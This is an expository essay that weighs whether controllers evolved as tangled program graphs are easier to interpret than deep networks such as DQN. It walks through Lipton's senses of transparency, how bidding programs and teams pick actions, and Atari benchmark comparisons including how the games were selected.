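# Are controllers built from small programs easier to interpret than deep networks?

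## What is being compared, and what does "easier to interpret" mean?

A controller, or policy, is the rule by which an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, turns what it observes into an action. Engineers can write the rule by hand. For hard tasks, such as steering through a building by camera, they usually let a computer learn it, most often as a deep neural network with hundreds of thousands of adjustable numbers. A smaller group of researchers evolves controllers made of short programs, each of which looks at only a few inputs. They often say that these controllers are easier to interpret, meaning roughly that a person can more easily find out how they work.

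Bayer, Smith and Heywood (2024) state the claim fairly carefully in *Emergent Braitenberg-style Behaviours for Navigating the ViZDoom 'My Way Home' Labyrinth*. They evolved a controller that finds its way through a simulated labyrinth from first-person video. They argue that convolutional networks, the usual choice for video, are hard to fit onto small robots and drones, and that it is "more difficult to decompose the resulting behaviour into specific behavioural components". The second point appears in the paper's introduction, without a citation or experiment to support it. It concerns behaviour, not how much code a person would have to read or whether they could then predict anything, though the word "interpretable" tends to suggest all three.

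### Policies, networks and programs

A reinforcement learning agent learns by trial and error. At each time step it observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. In the Atari video games that researchers use as a test bed, the state is the current screen, the action is one of 18 combinations of joystick and button, and the reward comes from the game score. A policy π assigns an action to each state. The agent searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward, E[Σ γᵗrₜ], where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. This objective depends only on reward, so it doesn't favour policies that people can follow.

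Deep reinforcement learning uses a many-layered neural network as the policy and gradually adjusts its weights to increase the reward. When the input is an image, the network is usually convolutional, meaning it applies the same small learned filters at every position. The standard baseline for evolved policies is the deep Q-network (DQN), a convolutional agent from 2015 that estimates how much reward each action will bring and picks the action with the highest estimate.

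Genetic programming starts from random programs instead. It scores them on the task, deletes the worse ones, fills the gaps with altered copies of the better ones, and repeats this for hundreds of generations. Kelly and Heywood (2017), in *Emergent Tangled Graph Representations for Atari Game Playing Agents*, used it to build what they call a tangled program graph, in which small teams of programs compete over what to do next. Their example of a single program, put into words and with its registers renamed A to D, runs:

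```
1. Subtract C from A and keep the result in A.
2. Divide A by D and put the result in B.
3. Replace B with its logarithm.
4. If A is smaller than B, flip the sign of A.
5. Hand back A.
```

A register is a memory cell, and a line may also read a sensor value in place of a register. If A, C and D start at 5, 2 and 1, line 1 leaves 3 in A, and lines 2 and 3 leave the logarithm of 3, about 1.1, in B. Since 3 is not less than 1.1, the program returns 3. If D starts at 0.1 instead, B ends up at about 3.4, so line 4 flips the sign and the program returns −3. The returned number is the program's bid. All the programs in a team run on the same screen, and the one with the highest bid determines the action or passes the decision to another team. Anyone can check a bid with a pocket calculator, but no one can tell from the five lines what the difference between A and C has to do with playing a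 video game.

A layer of a neural network, by comparison, multiplies each of its inputs by learned weights, adds up the products separately for every one of its units, and passes each sum through a fixed curve. With 400 units feeding 400 more, that makes 160,000 multiplications. The difference is more one of quantity than of kind, though. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, print a policy for Mountain Car, a textbook exercise in which a car with a weak engine has to rock its way out of a valley. It does the arithmetic of one layer with two inputs, position (s₀) and velocity (s₁), and three outputs:

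```
push left:   0.969·s₀ − 30.830·s₁ + 0.575
coast:      −0.205·s₀ + 22.592·s₁ − 0.630
push right: −0.763·s₀ +  8.237·s₁ + 0.054
```

The policy takes the action with the largest value. At position −0.5 and velocity 0.05, the values are roughly −1.45, 0.60 and 0.85, so the car pushes right. If the velocity is reversed, it pushes left. After trying a few inputs, a reader will notice that the policy mostly pushes in the direction the car is already moving, which is how to get out of a valley. A network can therefore be easy to interpret if it is small enough and its inputs have a clear meaning.

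### Three senses of transparency

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, complained that researchers kept calling models interpretable without saying what they meant, and proposed some definitions. Lipton focused on supervised learning (learning from labelled examples) and set reinforcement learning aside, but the definitions also apply fairly well to policies.

*Simulatability* is a person's ability to take the input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation in reasonable time. Lipton notes that this could refer to the size of the whole model or to the work behind one decision, which can differ enormously. *Decomposability* requires that each input, parameter and calculation have an intuitive explanation, as when one step in a medical model picks out all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150. *Algorithmic transparency* concerns the learning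 procedure. For example, one can prove that training a linear model reaches a single solution, but nobody could guarantee this for deep networks when Lipton wrote.

Evolution has no obvious advantage over deep learning in algorithmic transparency. It proceeds by random variation, and Kelly and Heywood ran it five times on each game, taking the best policy, or champion, from each run. Any advantage has to lie in simulatability or decomposability, and a controller can be better on one and worse on the other.

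A decision tree is a flowchart of yes-or-no questions. If a tree asks twenty questions before it acts, each as plain as "is the wall nearer than two metres?", a person can understand every step of a decision. But if no branch is missing, the full tree contains 1,048,575 questions, too many for anyone to read. A network with two inputs, two hidden units and three outputs has only ten weights and five offsets. These fifteen numbers fit on one line, and a person can work out a decision with a pencil in a few minutes. However, a hidden unit that adds 0.7 times the position to −2.1 times the velocity doesn't correspond to anything a person would think to ask about. The tree is more decomposable, but the network is far easier to take in whole. Lipton concluded from cases like these that deep trees and unwieldy rule lists could be less transparent than compact neural networks.

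The survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) instead treats these terms as nested levels, so any simulatable model also counts as decomposable and algorithmically transparent. The fifteen-number network doesn't fit that scheme well, because a person can work through the whole calculation without being able to say what either hidden unit does. Evolved programs raise the same difficulty, so Lipton's looser arrangement is more useful for them.

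When one of the Atari programs subtracts one input from another, the calculation is trivial to do by hand, but it is much harder to say what the result represents. Kelly and Heywood divided the screen into 1,344 tiles and described each with one byte, in which each bit records whether one of eight colours is present. The programs receive that byte as an ordinary number from 0 to 255. A value of 127 means that seven particular colours are present and 128 means that only the eighth is, yet the subtraction treats them as neighbouring values.

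### Parts of the mechanism and parts of the behaviour

"Component" is ambiguous too. It can mean a structural part of the mechanism, such as a program, a team, a neuron or a group of weights, or a behavioural part, which is a recurring piece of what the agent does, such as following a wall. Bayer and colleagues describe their labyrinth champions using both kinds of part. They count programs, teams and the pixels each program reads, and they describe one agent's behaviour as slow arcs, wall following and reorientation at corners. The structural parts need not match the behavioural parts one to one. For example, Bayer and colleagues did not remove hitchhikers, which are programs that never win a bid and so contribute to no behaviour.

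Roboticists ran into this problem in the 1990s. Nolfi (1996), in *Using emergent modularity to develop control systems for mobile robots*, evolved neural networks for a small wheeled robot that had to pick up objects and drop them outside an arena. The most successful of the five network designs had two competing modules for each of the four motor outputs. The module with the more active selector neuron took control, which is close to bidding. Nolfi found that the modules did not correspond to behaviours such as approaching objects or avoiding walls. Those behaviours belong to what Nolfi calls the distal description, the one an onlooker gives. The modules made sense only in the proximal description of how the robot responds to each sensor pattern from moment to moment.

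Behaviour depends on the surroundings as well as on the controller. A robot that turns slightly right at every step looks as if it is circling in an open room, but next to a wall it may look as if it is following the wall. Valentino Braitenberg made this point in the 1980s with imaginary vehicles that seem to have elaborate habits, although their few sensors drive their motors directly. An onlooker may therefore list more behaviours than there are mechanisms, and the boundaries between behaviours may not match those between mechanisms. Kelly and Heywood cite Nolfi's paper for the idea of emergent modularity, and they use "module" as another word for "team". That definition leaves open whether a team does anything an onlooker would recognise as one job.

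Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025) make a similar distinction for neural networks in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*. They distinguish structural modularity, where groups of neurons have denser connections inside the group than outside it, from functional modularity, where a component has a fairly independent and specialised job. They look for groups because single neurons rarely mean much in isolation. In *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, Béna and Goodman (2025) built toy networks that they could control precisely and found that structural modularity does not in general guarantee functional specialisation. I expect the same to be true in principle of evolved teams, so a diagram of a program graph shows very little about how the behaviour is divided.

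### Small, in parts, understood

Much of the literature treats three claims as one: the controller is small, it has parts, and knowing the parts helps someone explain or predict what it will do. *Multi-Action Tangled Program Graphs for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with Continuous Control* (Vacher, Beuve and colleagues, 2026) is a recent example. It compares compact evolved policies with a standard network of two 400-unit layers, which needs over 100,000 multiply-and-add operations. It then traces how the best evolved agent divides its work and concludes that the agent's decision flow is "fully interpretable".

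The size claim is the easiest to check, and for evolved policies it often holds by a wide margin. Kelly and Heywood report that their Atari champions execute between 116 and 1,036 instructions per decision on average, depending on the game, while DQN has more than 800,000 weights and uses all of them for every decision. At ten seconds per instruction, a person would need about 19 minutes to work through a single frame by hand for the simplest champion, and nearly three hours for the largest, which plays Ms. Pac-Man and has 111 teams in all. DQN would take over three months at ten seconds per weight. Both DQN and the Ms. Pac-Man champion are therefore too large for a person to work through in what Lipton calls "reasonable time".

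A tangled program graph has structural parts by construction, but it takes evidence to show that it also has behavioural parts. The evidence from the agent that Vacher and colleagues examined is mixed. The agent controls a simulated two-legged runner facing five kinds of obstacle, and it has five action nodes, each a bundle of six programs that drive the runner's six joints. One node handles walls, and another handles both jumps and stairs. The agent uses three nodes for a low tunnel, and two of them alternate every few steps while the runner is still far from the tunnel's centre. The agent can also match nodes to obstacles more easily than it otherwise might, because one of its inputs is the identity number of the obstacle in front of it.

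Interpreting a controller can also mean understanding why it works. The agent sends the runner to the jump-and-stairs node when tan(−0.75 × (obstacle number + angle of the front shin)), with the constant rounded, has the highest value in the team. Anyone can evaluate this formula, but it doesn't explain why an obstacle's number should be added to the angle of a shin. The published explanation covers the six formulas that choose a node but not the thirty programs that move the joints. "Fully interpretable" is a fair description of how the agent selects a node if it means that one can reproduce the selection, but that is far from knowing why the runner clears a wall.

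The expectation that programs will be readable entered reinforcement learning largely through *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2018), by Verma, Murali and colleagues, who trained a deep network to drive a simulated racing car and then searched for a program that imitated it. Their program for the accelerator uses two of 29 sensors. It sets a target engine speed of 0.44 on the simulator's scale if the car is almost exactly on the centre line of the track, and 0.40 otherwise, and uses a standard feedback rule to reach that target. The program is easy to read, but it was slower than the network, taking 61.6 seconds a lap against 54.3 on one track and about 159 against 110 on a harder one.

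Verma and colleagues set up their search to produce readable programs. They chose the programming language, supplied a template made of familiar engineering controllers, and gave the search inputs from sensors with names like RPM. They had not yet tried images. Programs evolved from raw arithmetic on pixels have none of these advantages, so it seems wrong to assume they are as readable.

Verma and colleagues did not test whether people understood the resulting policies. They called the policies "human-readable by construction" and wrote that interpretability "cannot be easily demonstrated via experiments". They did use a solver to prove limits on how abruptly the program could change the car's acceleration. This is a kind of prediction, though the solver makes it rather than a person. Kohler and colleagues have since criticised work that claims a policy is interpretable without attempting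 to evaluate whether it is.

Researchers can test interpretability with people, at least for short formulas. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) describes a survey that tested two of Lipton's notions, simulatability and decomposability. For simulatability, respondents picked a formula's output from several choices. For decomposability, they answered questions about how the formula behaves as one variable moves through an interval. Researchers could ask similar questions of two groups, one given an evolved program and the other a small network. Kelly and Heywood, Bayer and colleagues, and Vacher and colleagues did not ask people any such questions.

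## How does evolution build a policy out of many small programs?

In Kelly and Heywood's Atari experiments, evolution begins with 360 separate teams of two to five random programs, and each team plays on its own. Over hundreds of generations, new teams begin to delegate some of their decisions to older ones, and these links join the teams into a tangled program graph.

### Inside one program

Kelly (2018) gives the full specification in a doctoral thesis on the method. A program has eight registers, which all hold zero before it runs. Each instruction is a string of 23 bits. Three bits specify the register that receives the result, three specify one of eight operations, and sixteen give the address of an operand. The last bit determines whether that address refers to a register or a value from the screen. If an operation has no defined result, as with division by zero, the software stores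 zero.

If run as written with every register starting at zero, Kelly and Heywood's five-line example would return 0 on every frame, because none of its lines reads the screen. Suppose the first line subtracted the value of a screen tile instead of register C. If that value were 20, A would become −20. Line 2 would divide by a register that holds zero, so B would be zero, and the logarithm in line 3 would leave it at zero. Since −20 is less than 0, line 4 would flip the sign and make the bid 20, so the whole program would only return the tile's value.

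Chance and selection determine which tiles a program reads. A new program has a random length of up to 96 instructions and random bits, so its first addresses are random. Later, a mutation may flip a single bit. Flipping an address bit makes the instruction read a different tile, and flipping the bit that chooses between screen and register may make it stop reading the screen. Teams whose programs happen to read useful places score better and leave more copies. The resulting programs can read very little of the screen. In the labyrinth controllers of Bayer and colleagues, a program that bids reads an average of 36 of the 19,200 pixels in the frame.

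Kelly writes that 60 to 70 per cent of instructions may have no effect on a program's output, and gives a simple way to find them, which is to start with the register that holds the bid and go through the lines from last to first, keeping a line only if it writes to a register that matters further down. The software skips the other lines when it runs the program but doesn't delete them, because they can shield useful code from harmful mutations. A reader can skip them too. However, this procedure would keep all five lines of the tile example, since each one writes to a register that a later line uses, even though some algebra shows that they amount to a single number.

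### From bids to an action

In the original design, every program has one fixed action, such as "joystick left". Its arithmetic determines only how high it bids for that action on each frame. Two programs in a team may have the same action, so the team can choose it in two quite different situations.

In place of an action, a program may carry a pointer to the team that takes over if it wins. A team that no program points to is called a root team, and every decision starts at one. Each root team, together with everything reachable from it, is one policy. Here is a small policy with invented bids for a single frame:

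```
Root team
  program 1   bid 4.2   go to team 2
  program 2   bid 1.7   joystick left
  program 3   bid 3.9   fire

Team 2
  program 4   bid 0.8   joystick up
  program 5   bid 2.6   joystick right
```

Program 1 has the highest bid in the root team, so the decision passes to team 2. Programs 4 and 5 then run on the same frame. Program 5 wins with a bid of 2.6, so the agent pushes right. A losing program in the root team bid 3.9, but programs compete only within their own team.

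On the next frame, the decision starts again at the root. If program 1 now bids 3.8 and program 3 still bids 3.9, the agent fires, and programs 4 and 5 don't run. A small change in one number can switch the agent to a different part of the graph.

Pointers can also form loops. Suppose team 2 had a sixth program that bid 5.1 and pointed back to the root. Because the frame hasn't changed, the root would choose program 1 again and the decision would never end. Kelly and Heywood prevent this by allowing each team to be visited only once per decision. Team 2 therefore skips the sixth program and uses its next-highest bid, and the agent pushes right as before.

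*Emergent Policy Discovery for Visual Reinforcement Learning through Tangled Program Graphs* (Kelly, Smith and Heywood, 2019) describes a slightly different rule, which closes each link after one use but allows a return to the same team. Desnos, Sourbier and colleagues (2021) also use this rule in their open-source library for these graphs, described in *GEGELATI*. In the example, the decision would return to the root, where the link from program 1 is now closed, and end with program 3 firing. Both rules always lead to an action, because every team must keep at least one program with its own action. But anyone who traces a decision by hand has to know which rule the software follows, because the same graph and frame can lead to different actions under the two rules.

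### Why most of the graph does not run

The computation needed for a decision depends on how many teams the decision passes through, not on how many the graph contains. For example, a graph might have four levels, with four programs in every team. On the upper three levels, three of each team's programs point to separate teams on the level below and the fourth carries an action. On the bottom level, all four carry actions. The graph then has 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 teams and 160 programs, but a decision passes through at most four teams and runs at most 16 programs. A fifth level would add 81 teams but only four programs to the longest decision.

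Evolved graphs are less regular, but they show the same effect. In the largest of a dozen Atari agents that Kelly and colleagues measured, an average decision visits seven of 109 teams. Different frames follow different paths over a whole game, so understanding the entire policy requires reading much more than understanding one move.

Kelly and colleagues also traced a single decision in ViZDoom, a first-person shooting game with 76,800 pixels per frame. The seven programs of the root team read pixels from all over the frame. The five programs of the next team read mostly from the status bar at the bottom, which shows health and ammunition. Four more programs read mainly around the weapon in the player's hand, and a final team read across the middle of the screen before the agent fired. Kelly and colleagues suggest that the agent may have been checking which weapon it held. This is plausible,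 but it is based only on where the programs read in one frame. Checking it would require examining the programs' arithmetic or testing the agent with a different weapon on screen.

### The evolutionary loop

In each generation of Kelly and Heywood's experiments, every new root team plays five full games, and its fitness is its average score. Promising teams play another five games in a later generation, so that a lucky start counts for less. At the end of each generation, the software deletes the worst half of the root teams, along with any programs that no longer belong to a team.

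To refill the population, the software picks surviving root teams at random, copies them and alters the copies. In Kelly's version, it adds to each copy at least one program from those still in the population, removes at least one, and changes at least one. A program may belong to several teams, so the software changes a copy and the other teams keep the original. A change can delete, insert or swap instructions, or flip a bit.

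Occasionally a mutation also changes a program's action. In Kelly and Heywood's setup, the new action is equally likely to be a joystick position or a pointer to another team. These pointers connect separate teams into a graph. When a program in a new team points to an older root team, the older team stops being a root, and the new team can reuse the older one's policy.

From then on the older team stays as it is, because the software only deletes, copies and alters root teams. Desnos and colleagues point out that this protects useful teams, which cannot disappear unless evolution deletes all the teams that point to them and they become roots again. Kelly and Heywood (2018), in *Emergent Tangled Program Graphs in Multi-Task Learning*, relied on this protection to evolve policies that play three Atari games. They switched to a randomly chosen game every ten generations and scored the policies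 only on that game. Because teams inside a graph could not change, the policy did not quickly lose what it had learned about the other two games.

Larger graphs survive only if they score well enough, because a new root team competes with its simpler parent, which stays in the population as long as its own score is high enough. Kelly and Heywood tested whether graphs would grow anyway, just because mutations keep adding links, by giving policies random scores instead of their real ones. The champions did not develop into larger graphs, which is good evidence that the growth in the normal runs came from selection for higher scores.

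The software also checks that new programs don't bid just like existing ones. It keeps the 50 most recent frames from a sample of play and runs each new or altered program on them. The resulting 50 bids are called the program's bidding profile. If another program already has the same profile, the software mutates the new one again. Kelly's version also rejects a profile if all 50 bids are within a small threshold of another program's. This avoids wasting games on changes that have no effect, but it's a fairly weak guarantee of variety. A program that always bids 10 more than another will normally pass, even though both respond to the same things on the screen.

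### Hitchhikers

Only whole teams get a score, so a program survives if it belongs to a successful team, whatever it contributes. This allows hitchhikers to build up. Suppose program 2 in the example loses the bidding on every frame of every game. The team would play exactly the same without it, so selection does not favour a team that lacks it. Program 2 stays until a random mutation removes it or its teams die out. The check on bidding profiles does not help, because a program can have a unique profile and still lose every time.

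Hitchhikers can take up a surprising amount of a diagram. If a program never wins but points to another team, that team and everything below it may never run either, unless some other path leads there. Someone studying the policy could spend hours on a branch that doesn't affect its behaviour.

One can simplify the graph by recording which programs win and deleting the others. The simplified policy is certain to behave like the original only in the recorded situations, because a deleted program might have won in a new one. A program can also be a hitchhiker in one team and win often in another where the other programs bid less, so one has to check it in each team. The labyrinth champion's diagram still includes any hitchhikers, so the number of programs in it is only an upper limit on how many affect the policy's behavior.

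### Separate programs for when and what

Fixed actions suit a joystick, but many machines must be given a speed or a force. Smith, Heywood and colleagues (2021) aimed to extend tangled program graphs to actions that can be any real number, and to show that such numbers can also help in tasks with a fixed set of actions. Bayer and colleagues use them in this second way in their labyrinth controllers. Their agent can only move forward, turn left or turn right, but it calculates which of these to do instead of taking the action from a label.

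Bayer and colleagues pair each context program, which bids, with an action program. The context program with the highest bid wins, and its action program runs on the same frame. The action program has one register for each action, and the agent takes the action whose register ends with the highest value. If the registers for forward, left and right end at 0.4, 2.1 and −3, the agent turns left. On the next frame, the same pair might win again and turn the agent right.

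In the original design, the last winner of a decision determines the action. In the labyrinth version, it determines only which action program runs, so a reader must also understand that program's arithmetic to know what the agent will do. But a team can work with fewer members, because one pair can cover several actions. Bayer and colleagues allow only two to four pairs in a team and limit the instructions to addition, subtraction, multiplication and division.

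They also split evolution into two phases. For the first 500 generations, mutations can alter action programs but cannot replace them with pointers, so every policy is a single team. For the next 500, half of the mutations that affect an action replace it with a pointer. Teams therefore have time to become competent before other teams can build on them.

Vacher and colleagues adapted the method to bodies with several joints, in a variant called Multi-Action Tangled Program Graphs (MATPG). Teams still choose a path by bidding, but the path ends in a set of programs that all run, and each program's output becomes the force on one joint. If a set has no program for some joint, that joint gets a default value. In the best agent, which has two teams, a decision that goes through only the root team runs nine of the 36 programs, and one that also goes through the second team runs twelve.

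Earlier work had suggested that evolving paths and movements together was too hard, so MATPG evolves them partly separately. Two thirds of the population, 1,000 agents, are plain sets of joint programs without teams. The other 500 are graphs, and mutations can redirect their links to any of the plain sets. The plain agents are meant to learn ways of moving, while the graphs learn when to use each one. Vacher (2025) argues in *MAPLE*, a paper on the plain agents, that giving each action its own program lets people see which parts of the state that action needs. This is an advantage over a network whose outputs all depend on the same hidden units, although a list of inputs doesn't explain what the program does with them.

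The most successful version of MATPG also changes which agents survive. For each place in the next generation, the software puts the five obstacles in a random order. It keeps the agents that do best or nearly best on the first obstacle, then the best of those on the second, and so on. An agent that is excellent on one obstacle and very poor on the rest can survive if its obstacle comes first, whereas selection by average score would probably eliminate it. The software still scores only whole agents, not the individual joint programs inside their graphs.

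### What helps a reader and what gets in the way

The list of winning programs along a path is short, even in a large graph. Szolc, Desnos and Kryjak (2024), in *Tangled Program Graphs as an alternative to DRL-based control algorithms for UAVs*, evolved a policy that steers a simulated drone between trees. They argue that these graphs are more explainable than deep reinforcement learning because one can trace the steps that led to an action. They did not test this on people, and the list of winners leaves out part of the explanation. In the worked example, program 1 won because it bid 4.2 and program 3 bid 3.9. Explaining why the agent pushed right therefore also means explaining why program 3 didn't bid higher, even though program 3 has nothing to do with pushing right.

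The small number of inputs helps more clearly. If none of the programs that ran, including the losers, read a certain pixel, that pixel cannot have affected the decision, so no experiment is needed to rule it out. For example, if no program on the path reads the corner of the screen that shows the score, the agent did not use the score on that frame.

Explicit switching is also useful because a log of the winning teams shows on exactly which frame control moved from one team to another. An ordinary network has no such log, so an observer has to decide where one way of operating ends and the next begins. The log doesn't show whether a switch made any visible difference, because two teams may choose the same action.

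Shared parts make a policy harder to interpret. Suppose someone works out that program 5 wins against program 4 whenever there is an enemy on the right. That description could be wrong in another team, where a stronger rival might win on all of those frames and leave program 5 with only a few others. Whole teams can also have several uses. In one of the three-game policies from *Emergent Tangled Program Graphs in Multi-Task Learning*, seven teams took part in both Ms. Pac-Man, a maze game, and Frostbite, a game about jumping between ice floes. The count includes any team used for at least one decision in each game, so some of this sharing may be slight.

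Evolution scores the team's play rather than individual programs, which is probably the most serious obstacle to interpretation, because no program needs to have one recognisable job. Suppose a program bids too high when an enemy approaches, and the agent keeps walking into the enemy. A mutation could correct that program, but it could just as well make a teammate bid even higher on those frames. The team would then play well, but a person who read either program alone would misunderstand what the agent does.

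## Do small program controllers do the same job as deep networks?

A policy can be easy to explain because it does very little. Kelly and Heywood found an extreme case in *Emergent Tangled Program Graphs in Multi-Task Learning*, while evolving policies for several games at once. One of their initial random policies pressed up, right and fire on every frame of Centipede, a shooting game. It scored 12,890 points, compared with 8,309 for DQN and 11,963 for a professional games tester. One sentence explains this policy completely because of how Centipede works, not because the policy is a tangled program graph. One has to check that two controllers do roughly the same job before asking which is easier to interpret.

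### Results on twenty Atari games

In their 2017 experiments, Kelly and Heywood evolved policies for 20 Atari games. They ran evolution five times per game with the same settings, for at most two weeks. This allowed more than 1,000 generations in some games but only a few hundred in others. The champions then played 30 test games of up to five minutes each. The scores for DQN and the human tester came from the 2015 DQN paper.

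The evolved policies beat DQN in 15 games and lost to it in four. In the remaining game, Montezuma's Revenge, both scored zero. The evolved policies also beat the human tester in seven games. These nine games show the range of results:

| Game | DQN | Human | Evolved policy | Teams | Instructions per decision | Screen read |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double Dunk | −18.1 | −15.5 | 2 | 4 | 116 | 6% |
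| Battle Zone | 26,300 | 37,800 | 47,233 | 4 | 123 | 11% |
| Venture | 380 | 1,188 | 577 | 3 | 165 | 7% |
| Frostbite | 328 | 4,335 | 8,144 | 21 | 382 | 28% |
| Centipede | 8,309 | 11,963 | 34,732 | 28 | 516 | 39% |
| Bowling | 42 | 155 | 224 | 56 | 585 | 57% |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 2,311 | 15,693 | 5,156 | 111 | 1,036 | 83% |
| Seaquest | 5,286 | 20,182 | 1,368 | 22 | 392 | 37% |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 4,367 | 0 | 18 | 55 | 28% |

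The number of teams and the share of the screen describe the whole policy, while the instruction count is an average per decision. Kelly and Heywood's range of 116 to 1,036 instructions leaves out the 55 for Montezuma's Revenge. That policy runs the fewest instructions, but it never scores a point.

Some of the 15 wins are large. In Frostbite, the evolved policy scored about 25 times as much as DQN. Other wins may be due to chance. The evolved policy averaged 3,383 to DQN's 3,069 in Alien, and 7,010 to 6,687 in Chopper Command. In both games, the reported spread of the scores is more than three times the gap between the averages.

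The smallest successful policies probably play simply. In Battle Zone, a tank game, the player turns until a target is in the centre of the screen and then shoots. The targets are large, so a policy can find them while reading only 11 per cent of the screen. Kelly and Heywood note that their champion made little use of the radar display at the top, and it still beat the human tester. In Double Dunk, a basketball game, the champion's result was exactly 2 in every test game. HyperNEAT, an older method that evolves neural networks, also scored exactly 2. A basket is worth two points, and a policy that kept playing would be unlikely to finish with the same margin every time, so my guess is that these policies score once and then stop the game from going on.

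In *Evolving simple programs for playing Atari games*, Wilson, Cussat-Blanc and colleagues (2018) evolved small image-processing programs to play Atari games. They came to a similar view, finding "simple but effective strategies" when they examined their best programs.

Some evolved policies are more complex. In the multi-game experiments, the final Frostbite champion jumped between moving ice floes for about 1,000 frames to build an igloo, then walked in through the entrance. The final Centipede champion still shot from the far right, like its crude ancestor, but had learned to dodge. Graphs seem to grow larger when the game requires it, since the champions stayed small in the control run with random scores. But the Ms. Pac-Man policy, which had 111 teams, scored only a third as much as the human tester.

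### The choice of games

The DQN paper covered 49 games, and Kelly and Heywood picked the 20 in which DQN had fallen short of human level. This favours any new method they compare with DQN. Suppose two people each roll a die 49 times, and we keep only the 20 rounds in which the first person rolled lowest. The first person will average about 1.8 in those rounds and the second about 3.5, although neither is better at rolling dice. The effect is probably weaker here, because DQN's low scores are not just bad luck, but it still favours the new method. Kelly and Heywood state how they chose the games, and it makes sense to try a new method on hard ones. But the result can't show that evolved programs match DQN at Atari in general, because the experiment did not include the 29 games in which DQN did well.

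The choice of games has the opposite effect on the comparison with the human tester. It leaves out the games where DQN most easily reached the human score, so seven wins out of 20 may understate how often an evolved policy would beat the tester.

Even two less one-sided sets of games can give quite different results. *Optimistic Policy Regularization* (2026), which tests a method for training deep agents, reports a median score of 127.5 per cent of human level over 56 games. The median over the 49 games from the DQN paper is 21 percentage points higher.

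The score that counts as "human level" also differs between papers. For Ms. Pac-Man, Kelly and Heywood give the human tester's score as 15,693, while *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) gives 6,952. Both attribute their figure to the DQN researchers. On a scale where random play is 0 per cent and the human score is 100 per cent, the evolved Ms. Pac-Man policy reaches 32 per cent using 15,693 and 73 per cent using 6,952.

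### How large DQN is

Kelly and Heywood's figure of more than 800,000 weights for DQN is correct, but the actual number is about twice as high. DQN takes in the last four frames, shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels, and passes them through three convolutional layers, a hidden layer of 512 units and one output for each action. With all 18 joystick actions, the count is:

| Layer | Size | Weights | Multiplications per decision |
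|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution 1 | 32 filters of 8 × 8 × 4, at 20 × 20 positions | 8,192 | 3,276,800 |
| Convolution 2 | 64 filters of 4 × 4 × 32, at 9 × 9 positions | 32,768 | 2,654,208 |
| Convolution 3 | 64 filters of 3 × 3 × 64, at 7 × 7 positions | 36,864 | 1,806,336 |
| Hidden layer | 512 units with 3,136 inputs each | 1,605,632 | 1,605,632 |
| Output | 18 units with 512 inputs each | 9,216 | 9,216 |
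| Total | | 1,692,672 | 9,352,192 |

The 690 offsets bring the total to about 1.69 million adjustable numbers. Because the convolutional layers reuse their filters, DQN performs far more multiplications than it has weights. A person doing one multiplication every ten seconds would take nearly three years to work out one decision. The largest evolved champion needs about 9,000 times fewer steps.

The three convolutional layers contain under 5 per cent of the weights but do 83 per cent of the multiplications. Roughly speaking, they turn pixels into a form the later layers can use. A controller that receives the positions of the ball and the paddle as numbers can skip most of this work, whether it is a program or a network.

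### Deep agents since DQN

The DQN scores were two years old when Kelly and Heywood published their comparison, and deep agents have improved greatly since then. According to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), researchers in 2020 reported success in all 57 games of a larger Atari set. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the agent LBC an average of 11,236 per cent of human level, where 100 per cent is the score of a person who has had two hours to play. A few games with very high scores inflate this average, and human world records average 123,000 per cent on the same scale. On a scale where the world record is 100 per cent, LBC averages about 77 per cent.

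The 2017 result therefore shows that evolved programs could beat an early deep agent at games that were hard for that agent, but not that they can compete with deep learning now. An old network can still be useful for studying interpretability, as long as it plays about as well as the program.

### What a fair comparison needs

An ideal test of whether programs are easier to interpret than networks would compare a program and a network that have the same task, receive the same inputs and reach the same score.

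Two controllers do the same task only if they face the same rules, time limits, starting conditions and range of situations. Kelly and Heywood's multi-game policies had a harder task than DQN because each policy had to play several games, while DQN used a separately trained network for each game. One evolved policy beat DQN in Centipede, Frostbite and Ms. Pac-Man. Another scored 10 to 12 per cent less than DQN in Asteroids, Battle Zone and Zaxxon. In all six games, evolved policies trained on a single game had already matched or beaten DQN.

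*The same inputs* matter because much of the difficulty may lie in recognising objects. The evolved Atari policies receive one frame as a coarse grid of colours. DQN receives four frames in finer detail, so it can detect movement, but the frames have no colour. Neither has a clear overall advantage. A program that receives a list of objects has a much larger advantage, because the software that finds them has already done the part that is hardest to explain.

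Comparing programs and networks at the same score prevents a weak policy from looking interpretable just because it ignores most of the problem. Researchers could match scores by stopping a network's training once it plays as well as the program, or by shrinking the network until its score drops to the same level. Both methods require a network that can learn the task, and DQN failed in the labyrinth that Bayer and colleagues' evolved controllers learned to navigate.

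Equal training matters less here than it would for a claim that evolution learns faster, because someone can explain two finished controllers without knowing how long they took to make. It does matter whether the scores are averages or best results. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026), for instance, averages five runs per game for its deep agents and gives confidence intervals.

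### Newer evolved programs

Berghegger, De La Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Interpretable Visual Control Policy Search and Synthesis*, evolved programs that play three Atari games from the screen. They used graph-based genetic programming, in which a program is a network of simple operations that pass results to one another. During evolution, they tested each program under several conditions, so that it would not depend on one particular situation. They give these results:

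| Game | Human average | Program average | Best program | Best deep agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 14.6 | 19.47 | 21 | 21 |
| Freeway | 29.6 | 26.09 | 28 | 34 |
| Bowling | 160.7 | 172.2 | 223 | over 200 |

The programs do very well at Pong, where the maximum score is 21. In Freeway, where the player has to get a chicken across a busy road, even the best program scores below the human average. In Bowling, the best program scores well above the program average but only equals the 2017 tangled program graph, which averaged 224 over its test games. Berghegger and colleagues believe an expert could fully explain their agent's behaviour. Even if they are right, all three games have simple screens and goals, and a policy for Ms. Pac-Man would be harder to explain.

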